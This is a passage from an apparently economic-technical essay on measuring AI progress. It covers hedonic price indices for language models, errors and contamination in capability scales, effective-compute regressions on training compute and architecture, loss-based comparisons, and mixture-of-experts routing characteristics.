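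The price data consist of 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers, from February 2024 to August 2026. Zhu recovered most of them from archived copies of web pages. Providers charge different rates for input and output text, so each price is a blend of three parts input to one part output. Only 500 models had both a price and a capability estimate.

The index uses the time-dummy method, with capability as the only characteristic and a separate effect for each month. Zhu estimated the regression on 13 months of data, kept only the change between the last two month effects, then moved the window forward a month and repeated the process. Chaining these monthly changes gives the index. The rolling window matters because the coefficient on capability, the price gradient β, fell over time. One standard deviation of extra capability multiplied a model's price by about 3.5 in the first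 window and by 1.9 in the last.

Each monthly change splits exactly into two parts:

change in month effect = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

From January 2025 to July 2026, the average log price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year. Average capability rose by 1.46 standard deviations over the period, which the regression equates to 0.58 a year in log price. The quality-adjusted log price therefore fell by 0.51 a year (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89), or about 40% a year (10 to 59%). Matched-model indices fell by only 0.07 a year, or 7%. Since the average price rose, the whole quality-adjusted decline comes from the capability term, and any error in the capability scale directly affects the result.

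The matched-model indices fell so little because sellers rarely cut the price of a model already on sale, just as Intel had stopped cutting the prices of processors already on sale. The hedonic index fell in steps when new models arrived. February and September 2025 account for half the total decline. In each of the three months with the largest falls, listings also priced the month before moved the log index by at most 0.002. By removing listings one at a time, Zhu attributed 34% of the February fall to DeepSeek-R1 and 13% to OpenAI's o3-mini, and 43% of the September fall to GPT-5 nano. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

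DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini are reasoning-trained models, a kind that had hardly existed a year earlier. The regression could include them immediately because it used only scores and prices. However, reasoning-trained models use many tokens to reach an answer, so a price per token makes them look cheaper than they are.

The first version of Zhu's paper had a headline figure of 0.73 a year for January 2025 to August 2026. August was the only month with prices from live web pages instead of archived ones. Of July's 295 listings, 286 disappeared in August, and 233 of August's 242 were new. Yet the median price change was zero among the 203 models priced in both months. Zhu concluded that the August fall came from the change of source and ended the period in July. The paper discloses that Zhu made this decision after seeing the August result, but the evidence for it is strong.

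### Errors in the capability estimates

A model's estimated capability can be very inaccurate if it is based on only a few tests. These errors flatten the price gradient because the regression matches some models' prices with the wrong capability. Zhu compared three ways of handling them.

The method Zhu had committed to in advance, plausible values, draws 20 possible capabilities for each model from the range its scores allow, calculates the index for each draw and averages the results. The draws take no account of prices, so they add noise of their own and reduce the gradient to about 0.61 of its size without them. At the other extreme, Zhu used the point estimates as if they were exact. Regression calibration instead pulls each estimate towards the average for models that entered the data in the same month:

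adjusted capability = average + λ × (estimate − average), where λ = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here s is the model's standard error and τ² is the variance of true capability around the average, which Zhu put at 0.275. A model with the median standard error of 0.135 keeps 94% of its distance from the average, while one with a standard error of 0.5 keeps 52%.

The table shows the annual fall in the log price, with 95% intervals, first with all ten anchors and then without the six that Zhu later suspected. The gradient is the median across windows, measured in log price per standard deviation of capability.

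| Treatment | Fall, all ten anchors | Fall, without the six | Gradient, all ten | Gradient, without the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 (0.11 to 0.89) | 0.34 (−0.17 to 0.79) | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 (0.43 to 1.07) | 0.35 (−0.001 to 0.71) | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Point estimates | 0.89 (0.59 to 1.19) | 0.38 (0.04 to 0.72) | 1.00 | 0.48 |

The estimates run from 0.34 to 0.89, or from 29 to 59% a year, and Zhu does not know which treatment is correct. All six estimates are at least four times the matched-model rate, though two of their intervals include zero. Without the six anchors, the treatments give nearly the same estimate, so the differences come mostly from the anchors.

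### The audit of the anchor benchmarks

Zhu suspected that the six anchors were contaminated, meaning that some models' training data included the benchmarks' questions or answers. A model's score on a contaminated benchmark overstates its capability. Zhu had planned to test for this by comparing models released before a benchmark was published, which cannot have trained on it, with models released afterwards. Seven of the ten anchors had too few earlier models for this comparison.

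A second test sorted models by release year and checked whether models of equal estimated capability but different years scored differently on an anchor, after allowing for the bunching of scores near 100%. Zhu could apply it to nine anchors and found such differences in six: MMLU, WinoGrande, ARC, HellaSwag, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond, which sets the zero and the unit of the whole scale.

Contamination would produce this pattern, but so could other things. If a new training method improved models more in science than in common sense, recent models would also score unexpectedly well on GPQA Diamond and unexpectedly badly on WinoGrande. This ambiguity complicates effective-compute estimates, because a model with a new architecture and an unusual mix of strengths would look contaminated.

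The four remaining anchors are not clean either. The planned test could be applied to only three anchors, all of them among these four, and according to a table in Zhu's appendix it flagged all three. Two of the four are mathematics tests, so the reduced scale may measure a somewhat different ability. The estimates without the six anchors are therefore better treated as alternatives to the original estimates than as corrections of them.

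Dropping the six hardly changed the ranking of the 496 models. The rank correlation between the two scales is 0.998, where 1 would mean an identical order. The average gain in capability over the period rose only slightly, from 1.48 to 1.55 standard deviations with point estimates. But the price gradient fell by about half with point estimates and regression calibration, and by a quarter with plausible values.

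For example, suppose model A costs $1 and model B costs $4 in January, and model C enters in July at $4.

| Capability of A, B and C | Effect of one unit on price | January price implied for C | Quality-adjusted fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 and 2 | multiplies it by 4 | $16 | 75% |
| −1, 1 and 2 | multiplies it by 2 | $8 | 50% |

Both scales rank the models in the same order and put C one unit above B. They differ only in the distance between A and B. On the second scale, a fourfold difference in price corresponds to two units of capability instead of one, so C's extra unit is worth less and the fall is half as large in logarithms.

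Most of the usual checks on a capability scale test only the order of the models. Zhu's scale has a rank correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index and about 0.70 with a ranking based on which models' answers people prefer, but neither figure is evidence that the distances between models are right. The scale did less well on individual questions. On a set of chess puzzles, for instance, its capability estimates had almost no relation to an ability estimate based on the individual puzzles.

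Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes its index as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That holds if scores follow the S-shaped curve. A different curve could produce the same ranking from the same scores, but with different gaps. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, makes this point by comparing the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130.

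Changing the scale doesn't always matter, however. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how quickly existing models lose demand as the frontier advances. Replacing the paper's own capability measure with Epoch AI's changed the estimate by only about 3%, from 2.27 to 2.34 log points a year, even though the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.97, lower than in Zhu's comparison. With Epoch AI's index, demand responded more strongly to capability but the frontier advanced more slowly, and these differences largely offset each other. In Zhu's case, the gradient halved and nothing offset it. Analysts can't predict from a rank correlation which of these outcomes to expect, so they have to re-estimate the result on the alternative scale.

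Estimates, by contrast, are more precise for more capable models. The median standard error was 0.084 for the most capable fifth of models and 0.187 for the least capable fifth, since laboratories and leaderboards test frontier models more often. Zhu had expected the opposite, because the strongest models score near the top of many tests. This precision helps a rule aimed at frontier models, although an estimate with a small standard error can still be wrong if the scale is distorted.

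### The price of a completed task

The price of an answer depends on the number of tokens as well as the price per token. Zhu therefore also multiplied each model's price by the number of output tokens it needed for a fixed set of tests. The results were inconclusive. One version of the index rose by 0.31 a year, another rose by 0.79, and a third fell by 0.48, but all the 95% intervals include zero.

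The main weakness is the token counts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured them once, in July or August 2026, and Zhu had to apply the same counts to all earlier months. About two-thirds of the observations therefore rely on counts measured later, and the index can't reflect a model becoming more concise or more verbose after its release. The first version of the paper reported a per-task result, which Zhu withdrew.

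Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling by a factor of 13 a year, based on the cheapest way to reach each level of performance on a task. Zhu's data include only 14 of the 87 models that set those lowest prices, too few to confirm or contradict the estimate.

### Prices at fixed performance

Several other researchers hold quality constant by fixing a level of performance and tracking the lowest price for it. Korinek and McKelvey did this to estimate how fast the output of the US AI industry is growing. They took weekly data on the cheapest model in each tier of benchmark performance and averaged the monthly price changes across tiers. A new top tier entered the index only in the month after it first appeared, so its launch did not affect the index. The price per token fell about 97% a year, or 35-fold. Answers to benchmark questions also got 2.2 times longer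 each year, and adjusting for this reduced the fall to 94%, or 16-fold.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price, which accounts for the length of the answers. They regressed the log of this cost on performance and time, using models that no earlier model had beaten on both cost and score. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5.3 a year on GPQA Diamond and 11.7 a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. The estimate for SWE-bench Verified was 4.7, but with only 13 observations its 90% interval ran from 0.7 to 32, which includes 1, meaning no change in cost.

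| Source | What it follows | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | Same models, per token | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 7% |
| Zhu | All models, adjusted for capability, per token | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 40% (29 to 59% across treatments and anchors) |
| Zhu | Cheapest model above the January 2025 median capability, per token | Jan 2025 to Jul 2026 | 37% |
| Korinek and McKelvey | Cheapest model in each performance tier, per token | 2023 to 2025 | 97% |
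| Korinek and McKelvey | The same, allowing for longer answers | 2023 to 2025 | 94% |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of a given benchmark score | Apr 2024 to Nov 2025 | 81 to 91% |

The focus on the cheapest model doesn't by itself explain the gap between 40% and 97%, since Zhu's own cheapest-model series fell by only 37%. The periods differ, and prices may have fallen faster when the market was new. The choice of models seems to matter at least as much. Zhu's hedonic method gave a sevenfold fall in 2025 for 56 models with usage data from OpenRouter, the marketplace that also supplied Korinek and McKelvey's prices. When Zhu weighted the models by usage, the fall was about 22-fold. The interval is wide, from 5-fold to 58-fold, but the result suggests that weights and coverage can change a price index more than the capability scale does.

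None of these price declines measures training efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues come closest to removing the other influences on price. They kept only open-weight models, reasoning that because anyone can download and run them, competition holds their prices near cost. The price of a given score on these models fell about 4.6-fold a year on both GPQA Diamond and the mathematics problems. After they adjusted for hardware costs, which they assumed fell 30% a year, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained.

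That factor depends on which models they included. When the regression includes every open-weight model, rather than only those that set a new record for cost or score, the adjusted factor on GPQA Diamond drops to 0.85, with an interval from 0.4 to 1.7, meaning that costs rose slightly. The factor measures the computation needed to use a model, which a developer can reduce through distillation while total training compute, including the parent model's, goes up.

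For training, Korinek and McKelvey used an assumed efficiency gain instead of prices. They assumed that the compute needed to train a model to a given performance falls by two-thirds a year, based on other researchers' estimate of past progress in language models. This is in effect an effective-compute adjustment for a whole economy. They calculated that physical AI computation in the United States roughly tripled in 2025, and the assumed threefold gain turned that into nearly ninefold growth in quality-adjusted training. A twofold gain would have given about sixfold growth, and a tenfold gain about 31-fold. The calculation applies the same multiplier to every FLOP, whatever the architecture, so it cannot show how much a new kind of model contributed.

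### What carries over to effective compute

A regression of capability on training compute contains no prices, so it avoids several weaknesses of a price index. Zhu had only list prices, and large customers negotiate unpublished discounts. If those discounts grew during the period, actual prices fell faster than Zhu's index. Korinek and McKelvey had to assume that providers' profit margins stayed roughly constant. Bontadini and colleagues left DeepSeek-R1 out of their price trend because they considered its low price a strategy for entering the market, whereas it accounts for a third of the February fall in Zhu's index.

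The capability scale carries over, but its errors have different effects. Zhu's regression uses capability as an explanatory variable, so random errors in it flatten the price gradient. When capability is the outcome instead, random errors make the estimates less precise but don't bias them. The choice among Zhu's three treatments would therefore matter less. Contamination would matter more, because if recent models score too well on old anchors, the regression will attribute the excess to better training methods.

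Distances on the scale matter too, because converting capability into compute magnifies them. Ho and colleagues made this conversion with the equation

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where b is higher for better training methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, each of which used one training recipe at several sizes, and got an average of 0.168. At the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first gives 1.77, and e^1.77 is about 6, so the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year. The first Llama generation on its own gives fivefold, the second fourfold and Llama 3.1 twentyfold, and the full range of their estimates runs from 1 to 50.

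Stretching the whole scale evenly would change k and b in the same proportion and leave the result the same, but an uneven stretch, like the one in Zhu's audit, would change it. With k at 0.168, an error of 0.1 in a model's capability changes its effective compute by a factor of 1.8, and 0.1 is less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5 at their high settings. If a different choice of anchors halved the yearly rise in b relative to k, much as it halved Zhu's price gradient, the sixfold annual gain would become 2.4-fold. After three years, a developer's training run would have about 200 times the effective compute of the same run at the base date under one set of anchors and 14 times under the other, even if every model ranked in the same order under both.

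## Regressing capability on compute and design across released models

The conversion from capability to compute in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has one term for training compute and another for everything else that makes a training method better. To value a new architecture, an analyst has to split the second term so that the architecture gets a coefficient of its own:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + g × design + period effect + error

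A capability regression is a hedonic regression with capability in place of price. Design is a dummy variable, equal to 1 for models with the new architecture and 0 for models with the reference architecture. Its coefficient, g, is the capability that the new architecture adds at the same compute. The slope on compute, b, is the capability gained from ten times as much compute. The period effect covers improvements that reached all developers between one period and the next.

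### From a coefficient to a compute-equivalent gain

Suppose a developer trains a model with the new architecture on C FLOP. Leaving out the period effect, its expected capability is a + b × log₁₀(C) + g. A reference model with M times as much compute has an expected capability of a + b × log₁₀(C) + b × log₁₀(M). The two are equal when b × log₁₀(M) = g, so the compute-equivalent gain is

M = 10^(g/b)

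With b = 0.5 and g = 0.35, the gain is 10^0.7, or about 5, so a run of 10^24 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^24 FLOP. With b = 0.7 and the same g, the gain falls to about 3.2, because the reference architecture needs less extra compute to make up the difference. An error in the slope therefore matters as much as an error in the architecture's coefficient. Period effects convert to compute gains in the same way.

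If a model already exists and has good test scores, the analyst doesn't need g. Solving the reference equation for compute gives 10^((capability − a)/b), which includes everything that made this model better or worse than a typical one. The coefficient g is useful for a model that nobody has trained or tested yet, and for separating the architecture's contribution from that of better data or tuning.

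Stretching the capability scale evenly again leaves M unchanged, but stretching it unevenly can change M a great deal. Suppose reference models with 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP score 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0, and a new-architecture model with 10^24 FLOP scores 2.35. M is then 10^(0.35/0.5), or about 5. If we double all distances above 2.0, the reference scores stay the same, but the new model's score becomes 2.7 and M rises to 10^(0.7/0.5), or about 25, although the models still rank in the same order.

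The problem in this example is extrapolation. An additional reference model trained on 10^25 FLOP would score 2.5 on the first scale and 3.0 on the second. The new model would then lie seven-tenths of the way between the two largest reference models on both scales, and the gain would be 5 on both. The estimate depends much less on the spacing of the capability scale when the analyst can interpolate between reference models on either side of the new one.

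### Technical relations instead of market values

The coefficients b and g describe what happens when a developer trains a network, so unlike the coefficients in a price regression, they don't change with the market.

However, the coefficients in a price index only have to predict the price of a whole product, whereas effective compute depends on how the reference method would perform if it were trained with much more compute. Usually nobody has run that experiment. So b has to be the effect of compute alone, and g the effect of the architecture alone. Released models are poor evidence for either, because their developers chose the compute, the architecture and the data together.

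### A regression on 809 models

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) fits an equation of this form to 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The outcome is the score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, corrected for guessing and converted to log-odds, log(score / (1 − score)). The paper calculates training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. The regression includes dummies for the developer, measured against a group of small developers, and for three release periods, but it has no variable for architecture.

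| Variable | Coefficient | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much compute | 0.789 | |
| Release between July 2024 and March 2025, compared with October 2022 to September 2023 | 0.692 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek, compared with small developers | 0.282 | 2.3 |
| Microsoft, compared with small developers | 1.407 | 60.5 |

The gains are calculated with the formula above. For the later period, the gain is 10^(0.692/0.789), or 7.5. The slope of 0.789 is imprecise, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.41 to 1.17. Varying the slope alone across that interval gives gains between 4 and 47.

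The equation leaves 47% of the variation in scores unexplained. Even after allowing for developer and period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. On a mathematics test, the factor was 186. Some of this spread comes from fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to particular uses. Many of the 809 models are variants of the same base models, so they provide less independent evidence about training than 809 separately trained models would.

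The slope also varies with scale. When Mertens and colleagues split the 122 models from major developers at the median training compute, the slope was 1.096 for the smaller models and 0.467 for the larger ones. Combining these slopes with the period effects from the same regressions gives an efficiency gain of 1.7 for the smaller models, which is indistinguishable from no gain, and 51 for the larger ones. The gain for all 122 models together is 2.2.

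The flatter slope at large scale could be real, but errors in the compute figures would also produce it. Developers of large proprietary models rarely publish parameter and token counts, so the study used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for 16 models. Random errors in an explanatory variable shrink its coefficient toward zero, as errors in capability flattened Zhu's price gradient. In this regression, a flatter slope inflates every compute-equivalent gain. Suppose true compute typically varies by a factor of ten around its average and the estimates are typically wrong by a factor of three. A true slope of 0.5 then appears as 0.41, and if g is unaffected, a fivefold gain appears as 7.2-fold. The study's main patterns remained when it excluded those 16 models.

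The study concludes that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. From Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 2.5. The regression attributes +2.9 to compute, +0.7 to progress shared by all developers, +0.3 to the developer and −1.3 to the individual model. The −1.3 would mean that, relative to its own developer's typical model, GPT-4.5 used its compute about 44 times less efficiently than Llama 2 70B did. That might be true, but overestimating GPT-4.5's compute would also raise the compute contribution and lower the individual model's.

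A regression like this needs different model families to follow one law. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found support for this in about 100 public models. A few underlying abilities accounted for the models' benchmark results, and the families differed only in how efficiently they turned compute into those abilities. Neither study estimates the value of a new architecture. Mertens and colleagues also excluded ten reasoning-trained models because they had no data on inference compute.

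### Using the release date in place of design

An older line of work uses the date as a substitute for all improvements in method. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, studied hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023, with loss as the outcome. Their equation is

loss = E + A / (N × q_N)^α + B / (D × q_D)^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. The factors q_N and q_D measure efficiency. If q_D doubles, a developer needs half as much data for the same effect. The model assumes that both factors grow exponentially with time and are the same for every developer in a given year. On this basis, training became about 2.8 times more efficient each year, or 22,000 times over the whole period.

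Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects to the assumption that all developers are equally efficient. Some have better methods than others in the same year, and they choose how much data to use with those methods in mind. With only the data term and no irreducible loss, the equation becomes

log loss = constant − β × log D − c × year − β × ε

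where ε is a developer's unrecorded lead over the average for its year, and c/β is the yearly rate of progress. If developers with better methods also use more data, the regression credits data with part of what the methods achieved. The estimate of β is then too high and the rate of progress too low. But a developer with better methods might instead save on data because it can win without it, and then the rate is too high. In Whitfill's simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between data and hidden quality produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%. The sizes depend on how much hidden quality varies, which Whitfill had to assume.

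Some evidence suggests that the error is large. In experiments that keep the method fixed, β is about 0.37, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated about 0.04. If selection explains the difference, they overstated the rate of progress about ninefold. Correcting for this divides the logarithm of the gain by nine, so a 2.8-fold gain per year would become about 1.12-fold, and a 22,000-fold gain would become about threefold. The threefold figure is probably too low, since experiments on very small models have found an almost eightfold gain from architecture and training technique alone. Whitfill describes the ninefold figure as a first pass, and Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues attribute the low β to the scale of the models in their data. One of them has since called the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's newsletter.

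### Catching up to a fixed capability

A simpler method measures how quickly the smallest training run that reaches a fixed capability shrinks, without estimating the slope. Aaron Scher applied it to models from 2023 to 2025 in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Capability scores came from Artificial Analysis and compute figures from Epoch AI. For each capability level, Scher fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any model before them. The compute required fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold a year on a weighted average. Scher forecast a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold.

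This method compares models at equal capability, so the spacing of the capability scale hardly matters. But it has no fixed reference method, because it starts from whichever model reached the level first. If that model used compute wastefully, the next one makes progress look fast. Choosing the model that used the least compute at each step also favours models whose compute has been underestimated. Each line is based on only a few models, as Epoch AI points out, and some lines have implied gains of 30,000-fold a year.

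Part of the difference between 3-fold and 60-fold comes from measuring different things. In the data of Mertens and colleagues, the average efficiency gain shared by all developers was 7.5-fold over the whole period, but the compute of the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP. With small developers included, the fall was close to 8,000-fold. The models that use the least compute benefit from whatever their developers do unusually well, which may include distillation from a larger model.

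Epoch AI's newsletter collected published estimates of yearly efficiency gains in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. Including margins of error, the estimates ranged from a factor of about 1.1 to 300. The newsletter's best guess for all of training was a factor of about 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

### Experiments on single changes

Experimenters can avoid the selection problem by training models themselves. In their ablations, Gundlach and colleagues changed one component of a small Transformer at a time and measured how much compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Multiplied together, the separate gains would make a modern Transformer 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM baseline, but when they combined the changes, they measured a gain of a factor of 7.9.

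A capability regression with a separate dummy for each improvement makes the same mistake. It adds the coefficients, which is equivalent to multiplying the gains. The remedy is an interaction term, a further coefficient for models that have both improvements:

capability = a + b × log₁₀(training compute) + g₁ × design₁ + g₂ × design₂ + j × design₁ × design₂

A negative j means that the improvements partly duplicate each other. To estimate j, the analyst needs models with only one of the two improvements, and these may be rare. DeepSeek-V3, for example, differs from GPT-2 in its mixture-of-experts design, its attention mechanism and its way of encoding the positions of words. If such changes always appear together, a regression can estimate their combined value but not how much each contributes.

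### Gains that grow with scale

A scale-dependent gain requires another interaction, between design and compute. If x is log₁₀(training compute) − 23, so that a run of 10^23 FLOP has x = 0, the equation is

capability = a + b × x + g × design + h × design × x

and the compute-equivalent gain becomes 10^((g + h × x)/b). With b = 0.5, g = 0.35 and h = 0.05, the gain is 2.5 at 10^20 FLOP, 5 at 10^23 and 10 at 10^26. The new architecture's slope is only 10% steeper than the reference slope, but its gain quadruples over six orders of magnitude.

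Such differences are hard to detect in data on released models. Mertens and colleagues tested whether the slope changed between periods and found that it rose from 0.642 in the first to 0.802 in the last, but the 95% interval for the change runs from about −0.22 to +0.54. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's scaling exponent was 39% higher than the LSTM's. A 39% rise from 0.642 would be 0.25, well inside the interval, so the test could have missed a change as important as the switch to Transformers.

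If the analyst leaves out the interaction, an old innovation's growing advantage looks like a series of new innovations. The essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which Transformers are N times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025, with no improvements to training algorithms in between. An analysis by date would still find tenfold progress over those seven years, all of it due to the increase in compute.

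Gundlach and colleagues think something like this accounts for most of the 22,000-fold gain. They extended their fitted curves to about 10^22 FLOP, the typical compute of notable models in 2023, and reconstructed a total gain of 3,360-fold. The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352. "Chinchilla" scaling, a 2022 correction that led developers to train on more data per parameter, contributes a factor of 3.7. The scale-independent improvements combined contribute a factor of only 2.6. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about 20-fold. These totals depend on the LSTM's exponent, and they acknowledge that more careful tuning of LSTMs at every scale might improve it.

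Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, a study of image classifiers, found that the choice of benchmark and threshold could change the estimated rate of progress about tenfold. Progress looks faster with a harder threshold because early methods would need far more compute to reach it.

The measured rate of progress depends on which reference method the analyst chooses and how often they update it. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that AI companies compare new methods with old ones every few months. They would then count most of an innovation's gain at roughly the scale where they adopted it. Linking these comparisons produces something like a chained price index, whereas effective compute with a fixed reference is like a fixed-base index. In the hypothetical Transformer example, a chained measure would record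 N-fold progress in 2018 and none afterwards, while the fixed measure would reach 10N by 2025. The two are easy to confuse because both are measured in FLOP.

### Old and new designs have to overlap

To estimate g, the analyst needs models of both the old and new designs released in the same period. If every model before 2024 is dense and every later one is a mixture-of-experts model, the design dummy and the period effect are identical, so no regression can separate them. BLS's bridge regressions for new processors needed the same kind of overlap. A few late dense models would make it possible to estimate g, but developers who kept using the old design may have been unusual in other ways.

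The old and new designs must also overlap in training compute. If the old designs stop at 10^23 FLOP and the new ones start at 10^25, the estimate of g depends on extrapolating one of the fitted lines across the gap. The correlation between compute and time makes this problem worse. The training compute of notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite, so recent models tend to be both larger and better designed.

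Even with perfect overlap, the large differences between individual models would hide a modest gain. If the logarithm of efficiency is normally distributed, the 41-fold spread that Mertens and colleagues found implies a standard deviation of about 0.63 in base-10 logarithms, or a factor of 4.3. An analyst would then need about 7 independent models of each design to distinguish a fivefold gain from no gain at the 95% level, and about 35 of each for a twofold gain. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate of twofold for mixture-of-experts models, so the gain from an important new architecture may be too small to detect in the available data.

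More models would not remove confounding, in which the architecture's estimated effect includes the effect of something else its adopters do. Suppose the developers who adopt it first also have better data, which add 0.15 to capability. If the architecture adds 0.20, the estimate of g is 0.35. With a slope of 0.5, the estimated gain is fivefold, while the true gain is 2.5-fold. Developer dummies remove differences between developers that stay constant over time, but a developer may change its data and its architecture in the same release.

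Data quality is probably the most important of these missing characteristics. Epoch AI considers it plausible that most efficiency progress comes from better data, including text written by other models. One experimental study cited by Gundlach and colleagues reported that its own new dataset made training ten times more efficient, while most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* discusses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 at about one six-hundredth of the cost. It roughly attributes a factor of 8 to better data, 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning algorithms and 2.5 to software optimisation. These factors are guesses, but they show why a regression without a measure of data quality could easily overvalue an architecture.

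As remedies, Whitfill suggests running experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or finding events that change a developer's compute without changing the quality of its methods. A late delivery of chips might be such an event. For architectures, the most direct approach is to train the old and new designs on the same data, as researchers have done with mixture-of-experts models.

### Pretraining loss as the outcome

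Loss offers a way around some problems with benchmarks. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed using it to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity is a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 2 is like choosing between two equally likely tokens, and its logarithm is the loss. Loss needs no anchor benchmarks to link old models to new ones, and it has a direct relation to compute in scaling laws. If loss = E + A × (training compute)^(−α) for the reference method, then going from an old loss to a new one multiplies effective compute by

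((old loss − E) / (new loss − E))^(1/α)

The effective-compute estimate depends heavily on E, the irreducible part of the loss. Suppose α is 0.1 and the loss falls from 1.0 to 0.844. Effective compute then rises 5.5-fold if E is 0 and 42-fold if E is 0.5. Analysts can't observe E directly, so they have to estimate it from the shape of the reference method's curve.

OpenAI published the loss of 13 base models, going back to GPT-3.5, on text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since. Some of this sevenfold acceleration may reflect faster growth in training compute rather than in efficiency. On LessWrong, gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale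 up pretraining for two years, and that the sharp drop combined two years of delayed research with a rapid increase in compute. A regression that includes each model's training compute could test this explanation, unlike a plot of loss against release date.

Losses are also hard to compare between developers because different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens, give different losses for the same text, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Longer tokens each contain more text to predict. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes that effect, but models would still have an advantage on text that resembles their training data. This makes OpenAI's own codebase a particularly unsuitable common test, and OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of text is small.

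A more serious limitation is that pretraining loss excludes later stages of training. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning-trained model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. OpenAI's chart also showed little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He considers loss an excellent research tool but notes that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

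*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov, 2026) estimated how much progress isn't reflected in loss. Among open-weight reasoning models with equal base-model loss, scores on Epoch AI's index still rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier (95% interval 35 to 75%). The result was similar for code, web text and other training data, but Ivanov doesn't know whether it applies to proprietary models. If it does, an effective-compute estimate based on loss would miss about half of the recent growth in capability. Loss would still be suitable for comparing a dense model with a mixture-of-experts model on the same text before any further training, because the two then differ only in pretraining.

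## Mixture-of-experts models

Mixture-of-experts models are the easiest of the three new kinds of model to compare with the old kind, because both can train on the same text. Several groups have trained hundreds of mixture-of-experts models under controlled conditions, and one group fitted a regression that predicts a model's compute-equivalent gain from its characteristics.

### Routing and its characteristics

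Each layer of a Transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. In a mixture-of-experts model, the experts replace the feed-forward network in most layers. A router scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few that score highest, and adds their outputs, weighted by score. Many models also have a shared expert that processes every token. Without correction, routers tend to send most tokens to a small group of experts, so developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads.

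Ling-mini-beta, a test model from the Chinese company Ant Group, has 384 routed experts and one shared expert in each mixture-of-experts layer. Each token uses 12 of the routed experts and the shared one, so the activation ratio is 13/385, or 3.4%. The model has 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion (4.9%) are active. This share is slightly higher than the activation ratio because every token also uses the attention parameters.

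Another characteristic is granularity, which measures how finely a developer has divided the experts. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) defines it as twice the width of the model divided by the width of one expert. Doubling the granularity gives twice as many experts, each half as large, and the router activates twice as many of them, so the compute per token stays the same. An earlier study used four times the model's width instead, so a granularity of 16 in that study means experts twice as large as in Tian and colleagues' paper. A regression that mixed the two definitions without converting them would produce a meaningless coefficient for granularity.

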